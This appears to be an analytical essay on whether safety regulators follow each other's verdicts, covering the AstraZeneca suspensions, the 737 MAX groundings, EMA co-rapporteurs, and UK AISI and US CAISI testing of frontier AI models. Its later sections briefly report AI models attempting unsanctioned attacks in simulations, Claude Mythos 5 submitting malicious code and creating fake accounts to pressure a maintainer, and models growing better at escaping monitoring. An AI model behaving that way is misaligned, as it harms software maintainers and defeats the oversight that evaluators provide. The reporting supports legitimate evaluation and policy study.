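Germany probably reversed its position because of new case reports rather than by copying other regulators. On 11 March, the German vaccine regulator's statement *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, 2021) found no evidence of a causal link in the Danish case. Four days later, the institute's *Temporary Suspension of Vaccination with COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) described a "striking accumulation" of a very rare clot in the veins of the brain, combined with a shortage of blood platelets. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021) explained that two new reports that Monday had pushed the number of cases well above what it would expect without the vaccine.

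Reuters reported seven possible cases among 1.6 million vaccinations in Germany. Even if chance alone produced two on average, seven or more would occur less than 1% of the time.

Other countries' decisions still played a part. According to the German Federal Government's *COVID-19 vaccinations*, the institute reassessed the vaccine because several countries had already stopped using it after new reports of these clots. Those suspensions led Germany to examine its own data more closely, much as a first reader's recall may prompt a second radiologist to look again. They may also have made German doctors more likely to report a clot, so the German count may not have been fully independent of the Danish decision.

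Italy's medicines regulator, AIFA, is the best candidate for a regulator that set its own judgment aside. On 14 March, its press release *Unjustified alarm on safety of AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) stated that the deaths had only a "temporal link" with vaccination. The next day, its *Precautionary suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) announced a national ban and cited no new Italian evidence.

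The Local's *Italy suspends use of AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clot concerns* (2021) reported that Italy's health minister spoke to his counterparts in Germany, France and Spain before the suspension. The New York Times' *Europe's vaccine suspension may be driven as much by politics as science* (2021) described pressure on governments to follow Germany "out of fear of seeming incautious and for the sake of a united front". Reuters reported that AIFA's director general, Nicola Magrini, told an Italian newspaper the day after the suspension that the choice was "a political one" and that the vaccine's balance of benefits and risks was "widely positive".

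Magrini still thought the vaccine was safe, so this wasn't a cascade in the strict sense. His account fits conformity better, whether the motive was reputation or solidarity. But the Italian minister had also learned of the German cases, which were a legitimate reason to reconsider, and pausing for a few days to await the EMA's ruling committed Italy to very little. Reuters reported that the German health minister called his country's decision "purely technical".

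Italy's own evidence may also have been less reassuring than the statement of 14 March implied. By 22 March, AIFA had counted seven reports of the brain clots, two of them fatal. The count doesn't show how many of these reports AIFA had received before the suspension.

Some countries, including the UK and Belgium, kept using the vaccine after others stopped. Fortune (2021) noted that the countries that stopped did so against the advice of the EMA and the World Health Organization. A government that wanted to continue could therefore point to respected bodies that agreed with it.

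### What the European review found

On 18 March the EMA published a review that combined cases from across Europe. According to AIFA's summary, the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of blood clots, and no particular batch was at fault. The first suspensions, which covered single batches, had therefore targeted the wrong problem. But the EMA also found a possible link to very rare clots with low platelets, having reviewed 18 cases in the brain and 7 in multiple blood vessels among about 20 million people vaccinated in the UK and the European Economic Area.

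That is about one case per 800,000 people. In Germany, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021) had received reports of about one per 100,000 vaccinations, eight times the rate. More complete reporting in Germany could explain some of the difference. Part of it may also come from who got the vaccine. The New York Times noted that several EU countries had at first restricted it to younger people, who later proved to be at higher risk of these clots. Pooling evidence can therefore hide a danger to one group unless the figures are broken down by group.

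Italy resumed vaccination on 19 March. On 7 April the EMA's safety committee reported on its further investigation of the clots, and the agency added them to the product information as a very rare side effect, as the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *COVID-19 Vaccine Vaxzevria (AstraZeneca)* (2021) explains. The EMA still considered that the benefits outweighed the risks.

National decisions then diverged. Germany limited the vaccine mainly to people over 60, the UK offered people under 30 an alternative, and Denmark stopped using it completely. By this time all three had access to much the same evidence, but they differed in how much COVID-19 was circulating, which other vaccines they had and how much risk they would accept.

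The countries that suspended first were right that there was a problem with the vaccine, but that doesn't settle whether they should have stopped vaccinating during a pandemic. If Italy did conform, it followed a warning that later evidence partly supported.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed soon after take-off. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, and the two accidents killed 346 people. China grounded the model the next morning, citing the similarities between the crashes, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, the UK and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acted on 12 March.

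Most of these authorities had no test results of their own to set aside. The British regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder. A regulator could ground an aircraft for that reason without knowing what caused the crash or relying on another regulator's verdict. Other regulators may still have influenced the decision, since grounding the model was easier once China and Singapore had done so.

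The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, did not ground it until 13 March. On 12 March, it said that its own review showed no systemic problem and that no foreign authority had given it data that would justify action. The FAA was thus treating the other groundings as unsupported by evidence.

Canada grounded the model on 13 March, and the FAA followed within hours. Both cited newly refined satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights, and the FAA also cited evidence from the crash site. This evidence could explain why the FAA changed its position without copying other regulators. But by then it was almost alone in not having grounded the model and was under heavy political pressure, and President Trump announced the grounding himself. The public record can't show whether the new data would have been enough without that pressure.

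The approvals that came before the crashes were a bigger problem than the groundings. The FAA certified the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and EASA accepted it later that month under an agreement that lets each agency rely heavily on the other's work. Regulators elsewhere did much the same. The other agencies were open about relying on the FAA, but an outsider who counted each approval as a separate safety assessment would have overestimated the evidence that the plane was safe.

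After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft model could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already told airlines to instruct pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate became public only in December 2019, at a congressional hearing. Foreign regulators who left the aircraft in service after the first crash may never have seen the estimate.

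For the aircraft's return, EASA insisted on its own design review and carried out its own flight tests rather than relying on the FAA in the same way.

| Authority | Cleared the 737 MAX to return |
|---|---|
| FAA | 18 November 2020 |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 |
| Canada | January 2021 |
| EASA | 27 January 2021 |
| China | December 2021 |

EASA reached the same main conclusion as the FAA but added conditions. It let pilots disable a false stall warning that might distract them, and it temporarily banned certain high-precision landing approaches. EASA's 2021 approval was better evidence of safety than its 2017 approval, because its own tests could have led it to a different answer. The 2021 verdict was still not blind, because EASA worked alongside the FAA for months, knew the FAA's decision before announcing its own, and examined the same Boeing redesign.

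### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Data-protection authorities judge whether a chatbot handles personal information lawfully, not whether it is safe. But like safety regulators, they have to decide whether to follow the first authority that acts.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. It cited a leak on 20 March that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy in response.

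No other EU country issued a similar order. Spain opened an investigation, France examined complaints, and several German state authorities sent OpenAI questions. In April the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate, set up a task force. Ireland's data protection commissioner warned against rushing into bans that might not stand up.

The evidence behind the Italian order was mostly public. Anyone could read OpenAI's privacy policy, and the company had disclosed the leak. The other authorities therefore had few private findings to suppress, and they seem to have disagreed with Italy about how to respond rather than about what had happened. They also had more choices than pass or flag. An authority worried by Italy's order but unsure of the law could open an investigation instead of copying the verdict.

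OpenAI restored the service in Italy on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The Garante continued its investigation and fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal.

Italy also acted early against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. The Garante asked the companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

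This time more authorities restricted the app, but for their own reasons. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads in mid-February, after DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law. Downloads resumed in late April. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to comply with the law or withdraw the app, then in June reported it to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred users' data to China. Taiwan and Australia banned the app from government devices over security concerns.

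The Korean and Berlin regulators dealt with DeepSeek directly before they acted, so neither appears to have simply repeated Italy's verdict. Italy's order may have encouraged them to look into the company, but so may the app's sudden popularity. No public document shows what either would have done if Italy had not acted, and there is no sign that either ignored evidence in DeepSeek's favour.

### Why dates alone can't reveal a cascade

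Regulators can act one after another without influencing each other. Suppose four regulators follow the same public reports about a product but never look at each other's decisions. They will suspend it when the probability of serious danger passes 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% respectively. If new reports raise that probability to 6% on Monday, 12% on Tuesday, 25% on Wednesday and 45% on Thursday, one regulator will suspend the product each day. This would look like imitation, although the regulators differ only in how cautious they are.

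Conversely, decisions made on the same day can be mistaken for independent ones. Germany and Italy suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on the same day, but their ministers had spoken by telephone beforehand, and this pair of decisions has the best evidence of influence.

A dated statement from just before another regulator acts is much more informative. AIFA's press release of 14 March and the German institute's statement of 11 March, both responses to public alarm, are valuable for this reason. Regulators that say nothing until they act leave no such record, and a public statement may sound more confident than the regulator's staff feel.

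These episodes are also well known partly because many regulators acted within days of each other. Cases where one country suspended a product and no other followed get less attention, so regulators probably move together less often than the famous cases suggest. ChatGPT is an exception because the product itself was famous.

### Two assessors for each new European medicine

The EMA has long used two assessment teams for most new medicines, the nearest regulatory equivalent to double reading in breast screening. For a full application, its committee appoints a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, each supported by a team of experts. Under EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (2025), the two come from different national delegations. At least one must not have coordinated the agency's earlier scientific advice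 on the same product, so the review never depends entirely on people who helped shape the product.

The two now contribute to one shared report but still write some of its most important parts separately. The arrangement has changed twice since 2021.

| Period | What the co-rapporteur normally writes first | Access to the rapporteur's assessment beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2021 | a separate report, due on day 80 | none built into the timetable |
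| May 2021 to the end of 2024 | a critique of the rapporteur's report, due on day 95 | about 15 days |
| Since January 2025 | separate boxes in a shared report, due on day 82 | up to two days |

EMA's *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2021) is a template that either assessor could use, which reflects the older practice of writing separate reports. That practice first changed in May 2021, according to Palmi and Castelnovo's *Additional measures to allow experts to focus on COVID-19 activities*. The EMA needed staff for the pandemic, so the co-rapporteur began critiquing the rapporteur's report instead of writing a full one.

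The EMA made exceptions for COVID-19 products, gene and cell therapies, very complex applications and re-examinations of disputed opinions, so it seems to have considered a full second assessment most worthwhile in difficult or urgent cases. It described the measure as temporary, but *CHMP AR Revamp Project update* (Day, 2023) shows that the day-95 assessment was still in place two years later.

The second change came from a project to simplify the paperwork. EMA's *Revamp pilot report* (2026) lists the project's aims as reducing duplication, making reports more consistent, and saving time and resources. Preventing one assessor from influencing the other was not among them. In January 2025, the two teams began writing jointly after day 82 of each review, according to Pothet's *Revamp update* (2026).

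Under EMA's current template, *CHMP assessment report*, the rapporteur uploads a completed overview by day 80. By day 82, the co-rapporteur pastes 27 boxes of assessment, plus questions for the company, into the same document. Both must complete the sections on uncertainties and on the balance of benefits and risks "independently". By day 120, they merge their boxes into one position for the committee to adopt. After that, the rapporteur does most of the writing, and the co-rapporteur adds to those sections only to correct a major omission or express significant disagreement.

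This is closer to blind assessment than the critique was, because both teams have to do their main work before they can see each other's conclusions. But the template doesn't prevent the co-rapporteur from reading the rapporteur's overview on day 80 and changing a conclusion before day 82. The co-rapporteur couldn't repeat the assessment in two days, but could soften a criticism. The EMA could close this gap without asking anyone to write more by requiring both assessors to upload their work before either can open the other's.

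The EMA stores a copy of the document at each milestone, so its archive should contain both assessors' first opinions from before they were merged. With access to those copies, researchers could measure how often the two disagreed and which of them usually changed position. The reports from the critique period would provide a comparison, though the applications may have differed in other ways.

The two assessors share much of their evidence even when they work separately, because both rely on the company's application. In the EMA's pilot, companies filled in the factual sections of the assessors' reports for 11 medicines. Assessors often had to remove promotional language or add missing information, but in the typical clinical report they kept 64% of the company's text on safety. A second assessor can catch a misreading of the company's data but can't easily discover a side effect that the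 company's trials missed.

EMA's *European Medicines Agency pre-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026) states that generic medicines usually have one assessor (rapporteur) instead of two, and that the agency is testing a single assessor for some biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. If a company disputes the committee's opinion, different assessors re-examine the case. They are independent of the original team but know the first result.

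### Drug agencies that rule after the FDA

Drug agencies outside the United States often decide on a medicine after the FDA has ruled, so it should be possible to study whether they follow its ruling. But no published study seems to isolate the effect of the FDA's decision on theirs.

Researchers from the FDA and EMA compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications between 2014 and 2016. FDAnews' *FDA and EMA on the Same Page for Most Drug Approval Decisions* reports that they agreed up to 98% of the time. This high figure does little to show whether the agencies influenced each other, because companies mostly submit drugs they expect to pass. If two agencies each independently approved a random 95% of applications, they would still agree on 90.5% of them.

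The few disagreements between the FDA and the EMA were mainly about whether a drug worked, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. After all resubmissions and re-examinations, two drugs had approval from the EMA but not from the FDA. The EMA's committee has also rejected drugs that the FDA had already approved, including two in 2018, so it does not automatically follow the FDA's decisions.

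A study by Kim and colleagues, which RAPS also describes, is better suited to this question because the FDA always went first. It covers 36 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved through faster procedures between 2019 and 2023 and that European, Australian and Japanese regulators reviewed later. Those regulators often diverged from the FDA, which the researchers attribute to different procedures and standards of evidence.

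This is good evidence against automatic copying, but weaker influence remains possible. The study has no comparison group of similar drugs that the later agencies judged without knowing the FDA's decision. Their decisions might have differed even more from the FDA's if they hadn't known about its approval. The later agencies may also have seen better data. In the study of 107 applications, companies that applied to the FDA first often had more mature results by the time they applied to the EMA.

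A stronger study would compare one agency's decisions on similar drugs when it ruled first and when it ruled second, with the same trial data available each time. Companies may apply first to the agency they expect to be more favourable, so researchers would need cases where something unrelated to the drug, such as a backlog at one agency, had changed the order.

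## Who tests frontier models first, 2024 to 2026

Developers of frontier AI models decide which oversight bodies get access before release and when, much as drug companies choose which agency to approach first. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to give the US government access first.

### From joint tests to an American head start

The UK's AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing unreleased models. It had no American partner until April, when it agreed with the new US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. They shared their results before publication, so neither had to react to a verdict the other had already announced, but a joint evaluation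 does not amount to two independent opinions.

Security became a much larger concern in April 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured. Anthropic later gave Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model in the same line, only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time.

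The explanation came two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request also affected models the companies had launched on 22 September, which Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

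Officials gave two reasons. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the practical one: to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with Kelly's report that AISI had never missed an Anthropic model before Mythos 5.1. Either the policy was new, or earlier US reviews had finished early enough for AISI to test the models before release as well.

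On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. The Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) adds that the White House and both companies had not responded to questions about it. No official document describes the original request or the reversal, so the public account comes largely from unnamed officials.

AISI resumed testing models before release. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-deployment tests. One of the models tested was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

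### What a model's arrival reveals

A US-first rule can start a cascade only if the UK institute learns, or can guess, what the American reviewers concluded. It could ask them, because the two governments have had an agreement to share findings since 2024. Even if nobody tells it, the model's arrival may suggest that the US did not object.

The strength of the clue depends on what the US does with models it considers dangerous. Suppose it forwards every model it passes but holds back some it flags. The table assumes a 50% prior probability that a model is dangerous and that the UK's verdicts are correct 70% of the time.

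| Share of flagged models the US holds back | US accuracy | Probability of danger when the model arrives | After a worrying UK result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any | 50% | 70% |
| half | 70% | 43% | 64% |
| half | 90% | 37% | 57% |
| all | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| all | 90% | 10% | 21% |

If the UK institute considers a missed danger and a false alarm equally bad, it would set aside its own worrying result only in the last row. If the US is 90% accurate, this happens once it holds back more than two-thirds of the models it flags. An institute that considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm would flag the model even then.

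The stated purpose of the US review makes a model's release even weaker evidence that officials judged it safe. They wanted time to secure American systems, and they could finish that work and release a model to partners while still believing it was dangerous. A delay doesn't prove that a review went badly, either. Stan notes a Bloomberg report that the US government had earlier in the year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, but that rule concerns who may have a model, not what a review found about it.

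AISI might learn more from how long the American review took than from the model's arrival in London. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If they produce something concerning or surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual work, and serious findings lead to expert testing that can take several weeks. If American reviewers work similarly, a model that reaches London after ten days probably had clean early results, and one that takes two months probably didn't. A fixed review period for every model would remove this clue.

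The models launched on 22 September, by contrast, were already on the market when the request became public, so AISI knew that no US agency had stopped them. Access in turn added little to what AISI had learned from the launch.

Nothing AISI published afterwards suggests that it deferred to an American verdict. On 28 September, during the dispute, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Its December report was also unfavourable, describing models' growing ability to escape monitoring. But the US published no verdicts on these models for comparison, and AISI may have softened or dropped other findings without outsiders knowing.

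The White House asked for CAISI to test models before AISI, which was not obviously a bad sequence. A record of verdicts preserves more evidence when the body with the best tests goes last, and AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. But budgets are only a rough guide to accuracy, and US agencies may have classified knowledge that AISI lacks. The bigger drawback of going second was probably the lack of time, because a body that gets a model just before or after release has little chance to get anything fixed.

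### Two assessments of GLM-5.2

The best recent comparison of separate verdicts involves GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it, so no government could hold it back. Both institutes tested it and published their verdicts within about two weeks of each other. The American institute was still called CAISI at the time.

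| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | finished 8 July, released 17 July | between 7 and 21 July |
| Tests of hacking ability | attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and a set of security puzzles | 70 short tasks, and attacks on simulated networks |
| Closest earlier model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on networks |
| Compared with other open-weight models | probably the best | the best at the time of testing |
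| Cites the other's results | no | no |

CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2. AISI reached the same answer with its short tasks. On its simulated networks, AISI found a gap of just under seven months, but it considered this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was poor at long, multi-step work.

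The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two passes on the same test would be. But CAISI ran its agent tests on Inspect, AISI's open-source software (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), so a fault in Inspect could affect both sets of results. CAISI checked part of its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, which makes a large error less likely.

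Neither report relies on the other's findings. CAISI lists its sources as its own tests and the developer's claims, and mentions AISI only in connection with its software. The assessments may still not have been blind. CAISI's report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it after the stated date. The two institutes were also working together that month on another Chinese model. A sealed record of each institute's conclusions on 8 July would have taken little effort and removed the doubt.

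Their earlier figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, differ but probably don't conflict. CAISI tested it in April and put its overall capability about eight months behind the frontier. In a July post, AISI put it five months behind, but only on short hacking tasks. On one simulated network, AISI found it weaker than a model released seven months before it. A minister who saw only the two headline numbers could conclude that one institute was more worried than the other. AISI published later but did not simply repeat the American figure.

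Oversight bodies can be less independent of one another when they test closed models than when they test open-weight ones. Each body can test an open-weight model on its own computers whenever it likes and publish without permission. The developer of a closed model can set each body's start date, limit what it may do and negotiate what it may publish. Each of these choices can make a later body more dependent on an earlier one.

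### One shared report on Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI this time published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The report pools evidence from two main tests. ExploitBench had appeared in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, and "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network, had appeared in AISI's.

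| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws on which the model gained full control (out of 41) | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| "The Last Ones": average steps completed (out of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest US models completed it in six or seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well below the frontier but could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access.

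Kimi K3 never gained full control in ExploitBench, so a reader who had only that result could have concluded that the model posed little danger. Its one successful attack on the network suggests otherwise. If each institute had run one of these tests alone and announced a one-word verdict, one might have passed the model and the other flagged it, and readers could not have seen why. Because the institutes pooled their results, readers could weigh both only a week after the model's release.

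But a joint report hides any disagreement between the two institutes. Outsiders can't tell whether they reached the same conclusion independently or one persuaded the other, so they should treat the report as one verdict that rests on two tests. If each institute had recorded its own conclusion before they discussed their results, the public would have had both the benefits of pooling and evidence of how far the institutes had agreed.

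The report also shows how much a measurement can depend on details that a summary leaves out. It gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI's assessment earlier that month gave it 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. Neither document explains the difference, which doesn't affect the models' ranking. But if two rival institutes had published those figures, readers might have taken them for a real disagreement.

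### Judging after someone else has concluded

An evaluator can also start from the developer's conclusion instead of a new model. For example, a developer might publish a report concluding that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm, and ask an outside evaluator to review it.

An evaluator could agree with the developer that the risk is low but for a different reason, mainly that the models' capabilities are still limited. It could give the developer's safeguards much less credit and doubt that the developer's methods would detect a higher risk.

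In a count of verdicts, this would appear as two votes for "low risk", but the reasons matter much more than the count. The evaluator's reason, that the models can't do enough damage, becomes weaker with each more capable model, whereas a conclusion based on good safeguards could still hold as capabilities improve.

The two votes would also be weaker evidence of low risk than two ordinary passes. Suppose a developer would report low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, since it has an interest in the answer and may miss the danger. Suppose a reviewer with limited methods would agree 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. If the probability of high risk starts at 50%, the two conclusions together lower it only to 36%. Two independent passes, each 70% accurate, would lower it to 15.5%. These figures are invented, but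 they show why the evaluator's doubts about the methods should affect how much its agreement reassures anyone.

An evaluator that reviews a developer's conclusion isn't copying it, as long as the evaluator publishes its objections along with its agreement. Starting from that conclusion could still influence which questions the evaluator asks, and a separate assessment might look for dangers the developer's report doesn't mention. But an evaluator may need the developer's internal evidence to judge its safeguards at all, and a blind team working only from public material could miss weaknesses that this evidence would reveal.

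AISI faced a similar situation with Claude Mythos 5. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) published a study of the model's behaviour in October and noted that Anthropic had independently done its own analysis. This lets readers compare the two analyses. The note would have been more useful if AISI had also said whether its staff read Anthropic's conclusions before forming their own.

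### Measurements instead of passes and flags

None of the assessments of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 gives the model a pass or a flag. In 2024, AISI considered the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) added that AISI was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. AISI mostly publishes measurements, test methods and software, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes trends across more than 30 systems rather than ruling on each one.

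CAISI's reports place models on a continuous scale. Its method comes from school and psychological testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fits these values to the results of many models on many tasks. On its published charts, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it would solve the task 91% of the time.

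A scale this fine should make cascades much less likely. But governments and companies still have to turn the number into a decision, and they can reasonably reach different decisions from the same number. Both institutes found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. For a closed model that might be acceptable, since the developer can monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. AISI stresses that releasing an open-weight model permanently removes these options. Neither institute gave GLM-5.2 a pass, so an outsider who reads "similar to Opus 4.6" as one is adding their own judgment.

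Earlier results can also influence measurements by changing how much effort a body puts into testing. AISI has found that models perform better when given more computing power. The institutes' limits vary widely. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt at a short task and up to 100 million for a network attack, while CAISI allowed one million, counted differently, for its security puzzles. AISI also acknowledges that it made no special effort to bring out the full abilities of the open-weight models, so its figures are probably slightly too low.

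A body that has read a reassuring report might stop after its automated tests, publish a low score, and appear to confirm the report. The score would be a genuine measurement, but it would partly depend on the earlier verdict. Bodies could guard against this by setting their testing budgets, and the results that would trigger more testing, before they read anyone else's findings.

AISI's measurements could also become verdicts. In 2024 it hoped to eventually define capability thresholds and decide in advance which test results would cross them. That would make it easier to act on a dangerous result. It would also give other bodies a simple announcement to follow, so AISI should keep publishing its measurements alongside the announcement.

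### How much a US verdict should count

By August, ABC News reports, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its assessments. The lack of published assessments makes American conclusions harder to use. A foreign institute that knows only that a model has been released, or hears privately that the Americans were satisfied, has to take their conclusion on trust. An unpublished verdict is therefore more likely than a detailed report to start a cascade, provided that other bodies trust whoever issued it.

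They have some reason for caution. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, according to the same report, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI. Cairncross's office also reportedly asked developers to keep their models from AISI, so people with influence over the American verdict were among those trying to ensure that it came first.

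In November, ABC News reported critics' fears about CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House, but also the view that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. More money could improve its tests. The story gives no example of anyone changing a finding. The center has also had leadership problems. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one left after a few months.

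The possibility of pressure should still affect how other bodies read a pass. If a center with 70% accuracy came under pressure that turned half of its flags into passes, a pass would lower the probability of danger from 50% to only 43%, instead of 30%. A flag would still raise it to 70%, since nobody was pressing for flags. If the UK institute then got a worrying result of its own after a pass from the center, it would put the probability of danger at 64% if it knew about the pressure, but at 50% if it didn't, and in that case it might not pursue the matter.

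### An EU rule that counts silence as agreement

The EU AI Act can give a special role to whichever authority acts first when an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 79). This describes the Act as adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments.

A national authority that suspects such a danger evaluates the system. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it tells the company to fix or withdraw the system. If the company doesn't act in time, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and must then notify the European Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other national authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved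 and decides whether the measure is justified.

Under this rule, a ban can spread across the EU by default, but when a national authority examines a system and finds nothing wrong, its conclusion binds no one. This resembles the earlier example in which bodies fear missing a danger so much that a single flag, but not a single pass, starts a cascade. In the 2023 ChatGPT case, by contrast, other data-protection authorities could take no action on Italy's order without adopting it.

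If 26 other countries don't object to an authority's finding that a system is dangerous, it may be because most of them never examined the system. Suppose each has a 5% chance of testing it before the deadline, with an accuracy of 70%, and objects if its result is reassuring. The chance that none of them objects would then be 68% if the system is dangerous and 40% if it is safe. The lack of objections would raise the probability of danger from 70%, after the original authority's finding, to about 80%. A single additional worrying test result would be stronger evidence.

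Relying on one authority's investigation may be good enough for a provisional ban, and the alternative is to make 27 authorities repeat it while a harmful product stays on sale. But people may later cite the measure as the considered view of the whole EU. A register would prevent this if it recorded which authorities had tested the system, which had only read the file and which had done neither.

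Article 79 covers AI systems, such as a recruitment tool or a medical chatbot, but not the general-purpose models underneath them, which the Commission supervises. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making its AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Where the AI Office is the only judge, national authorities have no earlier verdict to follow, but no second European authority can catch its mistakes.
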